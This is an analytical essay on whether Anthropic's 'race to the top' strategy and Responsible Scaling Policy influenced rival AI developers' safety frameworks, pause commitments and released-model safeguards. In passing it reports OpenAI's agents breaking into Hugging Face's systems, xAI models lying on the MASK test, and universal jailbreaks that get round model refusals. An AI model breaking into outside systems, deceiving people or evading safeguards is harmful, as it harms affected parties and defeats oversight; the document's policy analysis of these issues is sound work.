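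Anthropic's defenders reply that influence requires being in the lead. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a 2025 essay by an outsider, interprets the strategy as staying at the frontier so that the company reliably has "a seat at the table" when the political decisions come. CA23 also grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reprints, includes a comment from Anthropic after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote conceding that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Perhaps the comment was about more than influencing rivals, since a trailing company can't do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic ought to clarify what it means.

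Dubach, in *Two Anthropics* (2026), suspects that leading may even reduce Anthropic's influence on rivals, because they have less incentive to copy it as it becomes a credible competitor for revenue and contracts. The article presents this as a tension in the founding thesis, without data. Amodei claims the reverse, so evidence could in principle decide between them.

Anthropic's own history offers a rough test of whether rivals respond more readily when it is among the leaders, but the two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them provides very little evidence. Anthropic published the RSP while it trailed, and rivals took months to answer it. In September 2026, when Anthropic was among the leaders, Amodei called for embedded evaluators and a slower pace, and The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within 48 hours. The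 faster response could reflect Anthropic's stronger position, but endorsing an essay is also much easier than writing and following a policy. OpenAI also had its own reason to welcome the idea, since its agents had attacked outside computers that summer.

Nobody knows whether Anthropic could have survived if it had chosen to stay behind its competitors. Training large models is expensive, and investors might not have funded a company that had promised not to lead.

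### Anthropic publishes no scaling policy

The narrowest of the four comparisons is with a history in which Anthropic still exists, hires people, publishes research and competes, but has no RSP. It is also the easiest to investigate, since policies have dates and texts. Anthropic relies on this comparison when it says that the RSP encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. The RSP didn't matter much if rivals' frameworks would have looked the same without it, though Anthropic might have influenced rivals in other ways.

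Dubach thinks that shared regulatory pressure could explain why rivals' frameworks resemble the RSP. The idea was also already circulating outside Anthropic in 2023. Karnofsky helped develop it before he worked at Anthropic, and the evaluation group now called METR published an explanation of responsible scaling policies in the same month that Anthropic issued the RSP. Without the RSP, another developer might have published the first such policy, perhaps a few months later and with weaker commitments.

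So the RSP may have mostly affected timing. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. If the law would have passed in the same form without the RSP, the RSP can have affected whether these companies had a framework for at most the 27 months from September 2023 to January 2026. It could have had a more lasting effect on what the frameworks contain or on the law itself, so those are the places to look for a large influence.

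This comparison leaves open whether the frameworks made any model safer.

### Anthropic keeps its commitment to pause alone

In this alternative history, Anthropic keeps its implied commitment to pause alone, which it dropped in the RSP rewrite of February 2026. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares (So8res 2026), explains why some critics prefer this baseline to Amodei's. AI leaders say that they can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that makes it right to take part, but he is confident that anyone who does has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances". Comparing Anthropic with a company that stops lets us consider what Anthropic could have done about the race, which a comparison with its absence takes as given.

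The most developed argument on the other side comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, and Mowshowitz summarises and disputes it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks that in many of the futures where things go well, companies that take the danger seriously are still building AI when the attempt at a pause fails. If those companies have stopped and their worried employees have left, he argues, only less careful developers remain. Mowshowitz replies that people who resign from AI companies and raise the alarm plainly have an effect, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

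Amodei objects to a pause for different reasons. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on others continuing to build AI, so Mowshowitz asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, disagreement about how rivals would react is irrelevant.

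There has been one small experiment. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security, and will wait 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

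A few hours later, OpenAI published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. A rival could make that proposal without delaying anything. Any matching response would have taken longer than a few hours, so it is too early to call the experiment a failure.

The delay may also be too weak an experiment to learn from. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The article accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But new versions of Claude came out in September and November as usual. The shares rose about 7% on the morning after the announcement, but this is hard to interpret because a large stock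 index was adding the company that day and funds had to buy.

Even in a trust dilemma, a pause gives a rival little reason to respond if the rival can't see it. The New Indian Express makes the same point about treaties. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. A company that kept its commitment to pause would probably need embedded evaluators to confirm that it had.

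How long Anthropic could have paused without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month when it matters most. If so, even a six-week stop would put Anthropic behind. Amodei has claimed that Anthropic had a lead of several months in early 2026 and gave up much of it by holding back its Mythos model. Both could be true at different times. Neither shows whether governments would have treated a complete stop by a leading company as an emergency, as people who favour this history are counting on.

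### Why the usual statistical designs struggle

Economists have standard methods for estimating what would have happened without a policy, but none of them works well here.

The simplest method is to compare the periods before and after the RSP. No frontier developer had published a safety framework before September 2023, and several had within a couple of years. But other events in the same period could also have led developers to publish them. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, for which it had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The models were also getting better at potentially dangerous tasks throughout. The dates alone can't separate the RSP's effect from the effects of these other developments.

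A difference-in-differences design tries to remove such shared influences by subtracting the change in a group that the policy didn't affect:

effect = (exposed group's change) − (unexposed group's change).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of companies with a framework rises from 0 to 75% in the exposed group and from 0 to 25% in the unexposed one. The estimated effect is 50 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Anthropic and Anthropic had no effect on the unexposed group.

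The second condition fails because Anthropic published the RSP on its website, where the unexposed companies could read it too. If Anthropic's example accounted for 10 of the unexposed group's 25 points, both groups would have reached 15% without it. The true effect on the exposed group would then be 60 points, and the design would understate Anthropic's influence. If governments had meanwhile put more pressure on the exposed companies than on the others, the design would overstate it. Both errors are likely here, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

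Synthetic control is a cleverer way to build the comparison group. Economists have used it to estimate how much a 1988 tobacco law reduced smoking in California. They averaged cigarette sales in other states, mainly Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado, weighting each state so that the average matched California's sales before the law. The average after the law then served as an estimate of what California's sales would have been without it. The reason to trust this estimate was that the two had matched closely for many years before the law.

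Such matching is uninformative for AI companies because every company had zero frameworks in every month before September 2023, so any mixture fits any company's past perfectly. Another outcome, such as the share of staff who work on safety, did vary before 2023, but companies define safety work differently and rarely publish the figures. The mixture would also still have to consist of companies that Anthropic's example hadn't influenced.

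All of this is made worse by the small number of frontier developers, which is about a dozen depending on where one draws the line. Say that eight are exposed and four are not. There are 495 ways to pick four companies out of twelve, which might be enough to tell whether a difference between the groups is just luck if the companies were independent of each other. But if the four unexposed companies all answer to the same government, its actions affect all four. The comparison is then closer to one group against one other group, and a gap between two groups could have any number of causes.

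A variation that compares companies by how many recruits they lose to Anthropic might do slightly better. If Amodei is right about recruiting, the companies that lose the most should copy Anthropic's practices soonest. Outsiders could estimate those losses from public employment histories. But the companies that compete hardest for the same researchers also tend to have the most capable models, and on the common-cause account those companies should introduce safeguards first anyway.

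### Chinese developers as a comparison group

Chinese developers are the closest thing to an unexposed group. Anthropic doesn't sell to companies based in China, and presumably few engineers choose between an offer from Anthropic and one from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the recruiting and customer channels Amodei describes should be much weaker there. But if Zarkesh is right that Chinese developers benefit from training on the outputs of Anthropic's models, they surely also read its publications.

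Suppose a Chinese developer published a framework when its models were about as capable as Western models were when their developers published theirs, and the framework did not draw on Anthropic's numbered safeguard levels. That would favour the common-cause account, since it would suggest that having capable models is enough to prompt a framework. A Chinese framework that closely followed the RSP would support the influence account, but Chinese developers would then no longer be a useful comparison group, because Anthropic's example would evidently have reached them.

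If Chinese AI companies published nothing about their precautions, that is what we would expect if Anthropic's influence had led other companies to publish theirs, but there would be other possible explanations. Chinese models have generally trailed the best American ones, so their dangers would arrive later. A company in China may also have good reason to show its precautions to its regulator without publishing them.

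The evidence from China so far is sparse and fits more than one explanation. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed the commitments that governments collected at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that set "red lines" and early-warning "yellow lines" for dangerous capabilities. The timing fits slow imitation of Anthropic, which had published its RSP almost two years earlier, but it also fits a response to governments about a year after Seoul. Several Western frameworks were also available to copy by then. Researchers would learn most from the details of each Chinese document, particularly any choice that only Anthropic had made before.

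### Tracing a single decision

This is a different method, which political scientists call process tracing. The researcher studies one decision, such as OpenAI's decision to publish a framework, rather than comparing many companies. They then look through the events leading up to that decision for the evidence that would be expected if each explanation were true.

A hoop test is a check for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If Anthropic's policy prompted a rival's, somebody at the rival must have known about Anthropic's policy, or at least its plans for one, before the rival decided. Proof that the rival had already planned its policy before anyone there knew would sink the claim. Passing the test helps only a little, since people at rival companies would have known about the RSP anyway. With invented numbers, if a claim of influence passes a hoop test 95% of the time when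 true and 60% of the time when false, passing raises a 50% belief to about 61%, while failing lowers it to about 11%.

Other traces would hardly exist unless one particular explanation were true. A "smoking gun" for influence might be a message in which a rival's executive says the company needs a framework because job candidates keep bringing up Anthropic's. Suppose a researcher would find such a message 20% of the time if the influence account were true, and 1% of the time if it weren't. Finding one would raise a 50% belief in that account to about 95%. Not finding one would lower it only to about 45%, because most companies don't write such things down or let outsiders read them.

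Amodei's recruiting story suits this treatment because it is specific and he says it holds "almost without fail". Recruiters usually record why people decline, and rivals would have held meetings about what to change. For a single practice, then, one could ask which candidates cited it, to whom, and what happened next. However, Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the rival a false impression of how much recruits care about it. Anthropic would still have influenced the rival, but the rival might drop the practice once it noticed this.

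Hao's account of Google is also process tracing, applied to acceleration. It links a change in Google's strategy to alarm inside the company about ChatGPT. Someone who thinks Anthropic sped up the field needs similar evidence about Claude, such as a rival bringing forward a training run or cutting short its tests because of an Anthropic release.

Even a perfect trace explains only one decision. It can't show whether the rival would have done the same thing six months later for some other reason, or whether founding Anthropic was wise, which depends on the combined effects of dozens of decisions. The companies hold most of the documents that would settle individual cases, and rivals have little reason to publish evidence that they were following a competitor. Lawsuits, official investigations and former employees are therefore likelier sources than company announcements.

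## Published safety frameworks: who followed, when and how strictly

Developers mostly don't disclose why they adopted a safety framework, but the frameworks are public, so anyone can check who published one, when, and what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, that had a framework in December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a stake in the subject because it says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

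### When the other eleven published

| Developer | First framework | Months after the RSP | Outside pressure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 | METR's advocacy, White House commitments |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | British request for safety policies |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The same, with the Seoul summit days away |
| Magic, Naver | 2024, after the Seoul summit | 9 to 15 | Seoul commitments |
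| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 | February 2025 | 17 | Seoul commitments, due that month |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (fuller) | 17 or 23 | Seoul commitments |
| NVIDIA | Between March and December 2025 | 18 to 27 | Seoul commitments, laws on the way in California and the EU |

Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models, Naver is a South Korean internet company, Cohere is Canadian, and G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates.

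Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's. That is fair for OpenAI, which first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind took eight months, which is more than a few. One critic of the strategy cites Meta's 17 months as a sign that the race, if there is one, is slow.

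The lag also depends on what counts as a framework. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the draft xAI published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. xAI took 17 months to publish a framework if that draft counts, and 23 if it doesn't.

Ahead of its November 2023 summit, the British government asked companies for their safety policies under a set of headings. One was "responsible capability scaling", so a company that answered in full had to address the subject of the RSP. In October OpenAI said it was working on a "risk-informed development policy", and two months later it published the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's decision came within weeks of both the RSP and the British request, so the dates can't distinguish the influence of one from the other. The request also wasn't independent of the RSP's ideas, which METR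 had been promoting that year and which the government's heading echoes.

Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" in its own answer to the British government, but its example was data sharing. It had given away costly data from red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and other developers had downloaded one dataset hundreds of thousands of times. Downloads are a more direct sign of influence than a similar policy, because a government request could explain the policy but not the downloads. However, download counts don't show how developers used the data.

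### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which went online on 21 May 2024. Four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the original sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. Of the other 17 signatories, nine had published a framework by December 2025.

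Six of those nine published in the month of the deadline, as we would expect if the deadline had prompted them to publish. If competition for recruits and customers had driven them, their dates should have been more scattered, because companies would have lost candidates at different times.

In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named seven signatories that had missed the deadline and not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. By December only NVIDIA had left METR's list. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. After the deadline, the pledge and the example of twelve other companies had little effect on the remaining signatories.

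Of the eleven followers, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted before the Seoul commitments, so their frameworks are the strongest evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI was 90% likely to publish a framework if Anthropic influenced it and 50% likely if it was only responding to outside pressure. Seeing the framework would then raise a 50% belief in influence to about 64%. Meta had signed a pledge with a deadline, so outside pressure alone might have made its framework 85% likely. The same calculation then gives about 51%, which makes Meta's framework almost no evidence of direct influence.

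Anthropic may still have influenced Meta through the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to do roughly what three developers had already done. Someone who thinks the RSP inspired those commitments could credit it with all nine later frameworks. But governments might have asked for frameworks anyway, because METR was recommending them and OpenAI would probably have had something to show. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, say that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. Both study these documents professionally, but they give no examples.

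### How much the frameworks require

METR's 2025 comparison counts nine elements that a framework might contain. The first is a set of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The others are protection for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, testing that draws out a model's full abilities, a schedule for that testing, accountability measures, and a procedure for updating the policy. METR lists which companies include each element but doesn't total them by company. The totals are easy to work out:

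| Developer | Elements included, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
| Naver, NVIDIA | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

The three companies that published before Seoul all have nine, while the nine companies that published later average about 6.9. So the fuller frameworks belong to the companies that Anthropic most plausibly influenced directly. These companies also have some of the most capable models, which gave them more reason to write a full framework whatever Anthropic did.

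Whether these totals show that standards rose depends on how companies without a framework are counted. In May 2024 only three of the twelve had one, and METR found the same main elements in all three, so their average was nine. By December 2025 the average across all twelve was about 7.4 and the lowest score was four, so standards fell if companies without a framework are left out. If those companies score zero instead, the average for the same twelve rose from 2.25 to about 7.4 and the lowest score rose from zero to four. The second method is better for judging a race to the top, because a Cohere framework with four elements is presumably no worse than no framework, though it also gives a company credit for any document at all.

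The totals also don't show how strict each element is. OpenAI says it won't release a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and that a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. Amazon says that when a model crosses a critical threshold, the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards". xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Meta sets its thresholds by how far AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which could be a much harder test to meet than a meaningful increase in risk. Cohere's framework mainly covers harms such as malware, discriminatory decisions and insecure code, and barely addresses the catastrophes for which Anthropic wrote the RSP.

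Some of the wording is close enough to suggest copying. Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction described a model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons describes meaningful help to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Microsoft's similar threshold describes help to a medium-skilled person with, for example, a science or engineering education. Either these companies read each other's drafts or they consulted the same small group of weapons specialists. METR quotes the 2025 versions, and by then the companies had had time to read each other's frameworks. With little work, a researcher could trace each phrase to the first version in which it appeared and find out who borrowed from whom.

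### Whether the weakest companies are catching up

If rivals are racing to the top, the lowest scores should rise and the gap between the best and worst companies should shrink. METR's comparison isn't enough to test this because it covers a single point in time, but two other organisations grade companies repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to give letter grades for its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk.

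Grades like these have two problems as evidence about the race to the top. The institute's index covers far more than frameworks, including present-day harms and how openly a company shares information, so a company can improve its grade without changing its framework. The institute has also added companies and changed its questions between editions, so a better grade may come from a different question. A fair test would apply the same questions to every version of every framework since 2023. Most of the old versions are still available, so somebody could do this now.

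Without such a test, the best evidence is the changes in individual frameworks, which go in both directions. xAI replaced its placeholders with a usable document. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. But OpenAI moved the risks of AI persuasion out of its framework in 2025, and Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP in 2026. The removals may be sensible, but they mean that a shrinking gap between companies wouldn't prove much, because the gap also shrinks when the strictest company relaxes its framework.

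Assessing a framework's text also doesn't show whether the company follows it. Gallagher, whose organisation The Midas Project tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies, describes three cases.

- **OpenAI.** In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher says the framework then required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure.
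- **Google.** The same month it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. It first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on all along.
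- **xAI.** Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%.

These are a watchdog's allegations, and each company has an explanation. But OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both have all nine elements in METR's comparison, so a full framework evidently doesn't prevent this kind of dispute. Outsiders could see that an xAI model had exceeded the company's limit because the limit was unusually clear. A company with a vaguer limit would have been harder to catch, and would have looked better on a scorecard of published breaches.

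Clear thresholds can also discourage honesty inside a company. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that under the old RSP there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, if no model ever crosses a strict framework's thresholds, the models might be safe or the testing might be lenient, and readers of the framework can't tell which.

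### Pressure to be safer is not a guarantee

The critic who complained about Meta's 17 months argues that competition can push companies to be safer without ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. This would matter even if every framework were strict and every company followed its own. If customers complain that a chatbot is unreliable, its developer will try to fix it and rivals will hurry to match the fix, but that doesn't bring every relevant developer up to an adequate standard. The critic calls this the adoption problem and proposes pairing the race to the top with rules that raise the minimum. The critic also grants that Anthropic doesn't appear to have claimed that a race to the top is enough.

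How much this matters depends on how unequal the developers are. Suppose there are five, that each of four careful ones has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a careless fifth has an 8% chance. If the chances are independent, the total is about 15%. If Anthropic's example leads all four careful companies to halve their risk, the total falls to about 12%. Halving the risk at the careless company alone does about as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why a count of followers can mislead. The companies that copy a safeguard most readily are likely to be the ones that were already fairly careful, and the six Seoul signatories without a framework may matter as much as several of the twelve with one. (Or they may matter very little, if their models are too weak to be dangerous.)

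Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, made a similar point about the Seoul commitments at the time. He welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said regulation would have to accompany it (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

### Clauses that let a company lower its standards

A framework can also allow its developer to weaken it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the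 rival's.

These are real constraints, and the requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful, since announcing it would hurt OpenAI's reputation. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse AI can use that model, so a second one adds less risk. The condition is therefore easier to meet when the clause applies, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether it has been met.

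Anthropic had a similar clause first, so this one doesn't necessarily show a rival abandoning Anthropic's standard. Williams and Freund trace the history of Anthropic's clause through two versions of its RSP. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing on an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. If it did, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

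OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic did. If publishing a framework three months after the RSP is evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic, then the six-month gap is evidence that it copied the exception too. A common cause explains the clause at least as well, because any company that fears being undercut has a reason to want one. But supporters of the influence account can't treat timing as evidence only for the improvements, since an influential company can spread loopholes too.

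Clauses like these allow each company to lower its standards toward those of its least careful rival. If several do, any company that stays strict faces more rivals with lower standards. OpenAI's fourth condition limits how far this can go but doesn't prevent it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause alone when it rewrote the RSP. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this nineteen months earlier, in July 2024, when they wrote that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and compute suppliers would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Their prediction deserves more credit than an explanation offered afterwards because they made it in advance.

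Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a different reason: one company's caution doesn't determine the total risk. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

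The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will maintain its ASL-3 protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, publish its safety goals, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. Security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of model weights is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also stopped specifying numbered safety levels for future models and instead asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

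They also point out that the new version reverses the policy's starting point. Under the old version, Anthropic began with strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements could lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic knew exactly what every rival was doing. When it doesn't know, the safeguards depend on the starting point, and Anthropic concedes in the new version that in many cases it won't have enough information.

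The promises that still depend on competitors are in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
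| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything |

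The threshold for "highly capable" is high. In the February version, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it means either that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because AI is automating the research.

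Neither of the appendix's promises to delay covers the case the rewrite was mostly about, in which Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless. The second row applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. If there were five, each with an independent 90% chance of having such measures, the chance that all five did would be only 59%, and Anthropic would still need the evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, though a promise to consider something is hard to break. It described the April changes as mostly clarificatory.

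The second row is still a public offer to reciprocate, which has some value to a rival that would be careful if others were. Askell and colleagues' model predicts that such offers help in a trust dilemma. They help much less if rivals doubt that Anthropic could verify the rivals' safety, or if the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

The third row comes closer than anything else in any version of the RSP to a race to the top that binds Anthropic itself. Williams and Freund think it supports such a race and encourage other companies to copy it. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted a similar clause, that would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than another framework would be, because few outside pressures would push a rival to promise to match its competitors' safeguards.

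The rewrite also affects how Anthropic compares with other companies. METR's December 2025 comparison lists Anthropic as having conditions for halting development, but that is based on the old policy. METR also quotes Meta's framework, which commits Meta to stopping development if a model reaches the framework's critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Read literally, that is now a firmer promise than Anthropic's. Few people would conclude that Meta is the more cautious company, which is a reason to distrust rankings based on the text of the policies.

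### What rivals have done since

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adding the new transparency measures that Anthropic offered in exchange. They reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception, which would have rewarded arguments that Anthropic's own extra risk was small.

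OpenAI is the rival to check first, because it has changed the most since then. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the new Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic had already split its documents this way. Gallagher complains that Anthropic's legal document defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and expects other companies to follow Anthropic in keeping legal commitments to a minimum. But OpenAI may have arrived at the same arrangement independently, since a company that wants to promise more than the law requires has an obvious reason to keep the extra promises out of its legal filings.

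In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety changes OpenAI described were mostly stricter, including stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. They therefore give little sign that OpenAI was following Anthropic in loosening its rules, and little sign that it was following Anthropic in tightening them, since a break-in by its own agents would make almost any company do that.

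According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI was rewriting its framework just after breaking up the team that had assessed catastrophic risks, and the framework's text alone would be a poor guide to what OpenAI could carry out.

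By autumn OpenAI was also arguing for collective commitments, as Anthropic had in February. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes containing models in isolated test environments during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and adding further protections on release. On 30 November OpenAI proposed standards for every leading developer. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, beginning with proof that they can monitor a system's behaviour. OpenAI wanted a common rule so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage.

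This is close to the industry-wide half of Anthropic's rewrite. Both companies now propose thresholds that call for a demonstration of safety, and both say that the strongest requirements should apply to everyone. Anthropic's influence would easily explain the resemblance, but so would each company's fear of slowing down alone. OpenAI's promises about what it will do by itself are more informative, and they can be judged by comparing the rewritten Preparedness Framework with *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). Williams and Freund's worry will have come true if the new version drops the requirement for safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, or loosens the four conditions on lowering standards, and offers nothing like Anthropic's risk reports in return.

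## Safeguards on released models

The protections on released models are a better test of whether practice improved than developers' frameworks are, because a company like OpenAI can rewrite its framework without changing anything a ChatGPT user encounters. Protections against biological weapons make a good case study because several developers added them within a few months of each other in 2025. Most described them in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

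### Who added what, and when

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. It trained its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, they mainly target universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, and a universal one works on question after question, so an attacker could use it to extract a whole weapons procedure. The classifiers aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin.

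| Date in 2025 | Developer and model | Safeguard against biological misuse | Developer's own view of the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | A monitor that can block answers | Below its High threshold |
| 22 May | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Undecided whether the model needs ASL-3 |
| 17 July | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | A two-stage monitor, account bans, a bug bounty | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
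| 1 August | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Extra filters, usage monitoring, account limits | Past an early alert, undecided about the critical level |
| 7 August | OpenAI, GPT-5 (the "thinking" version) | The safeguards that go with High | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that Agent was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 three weeks later, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

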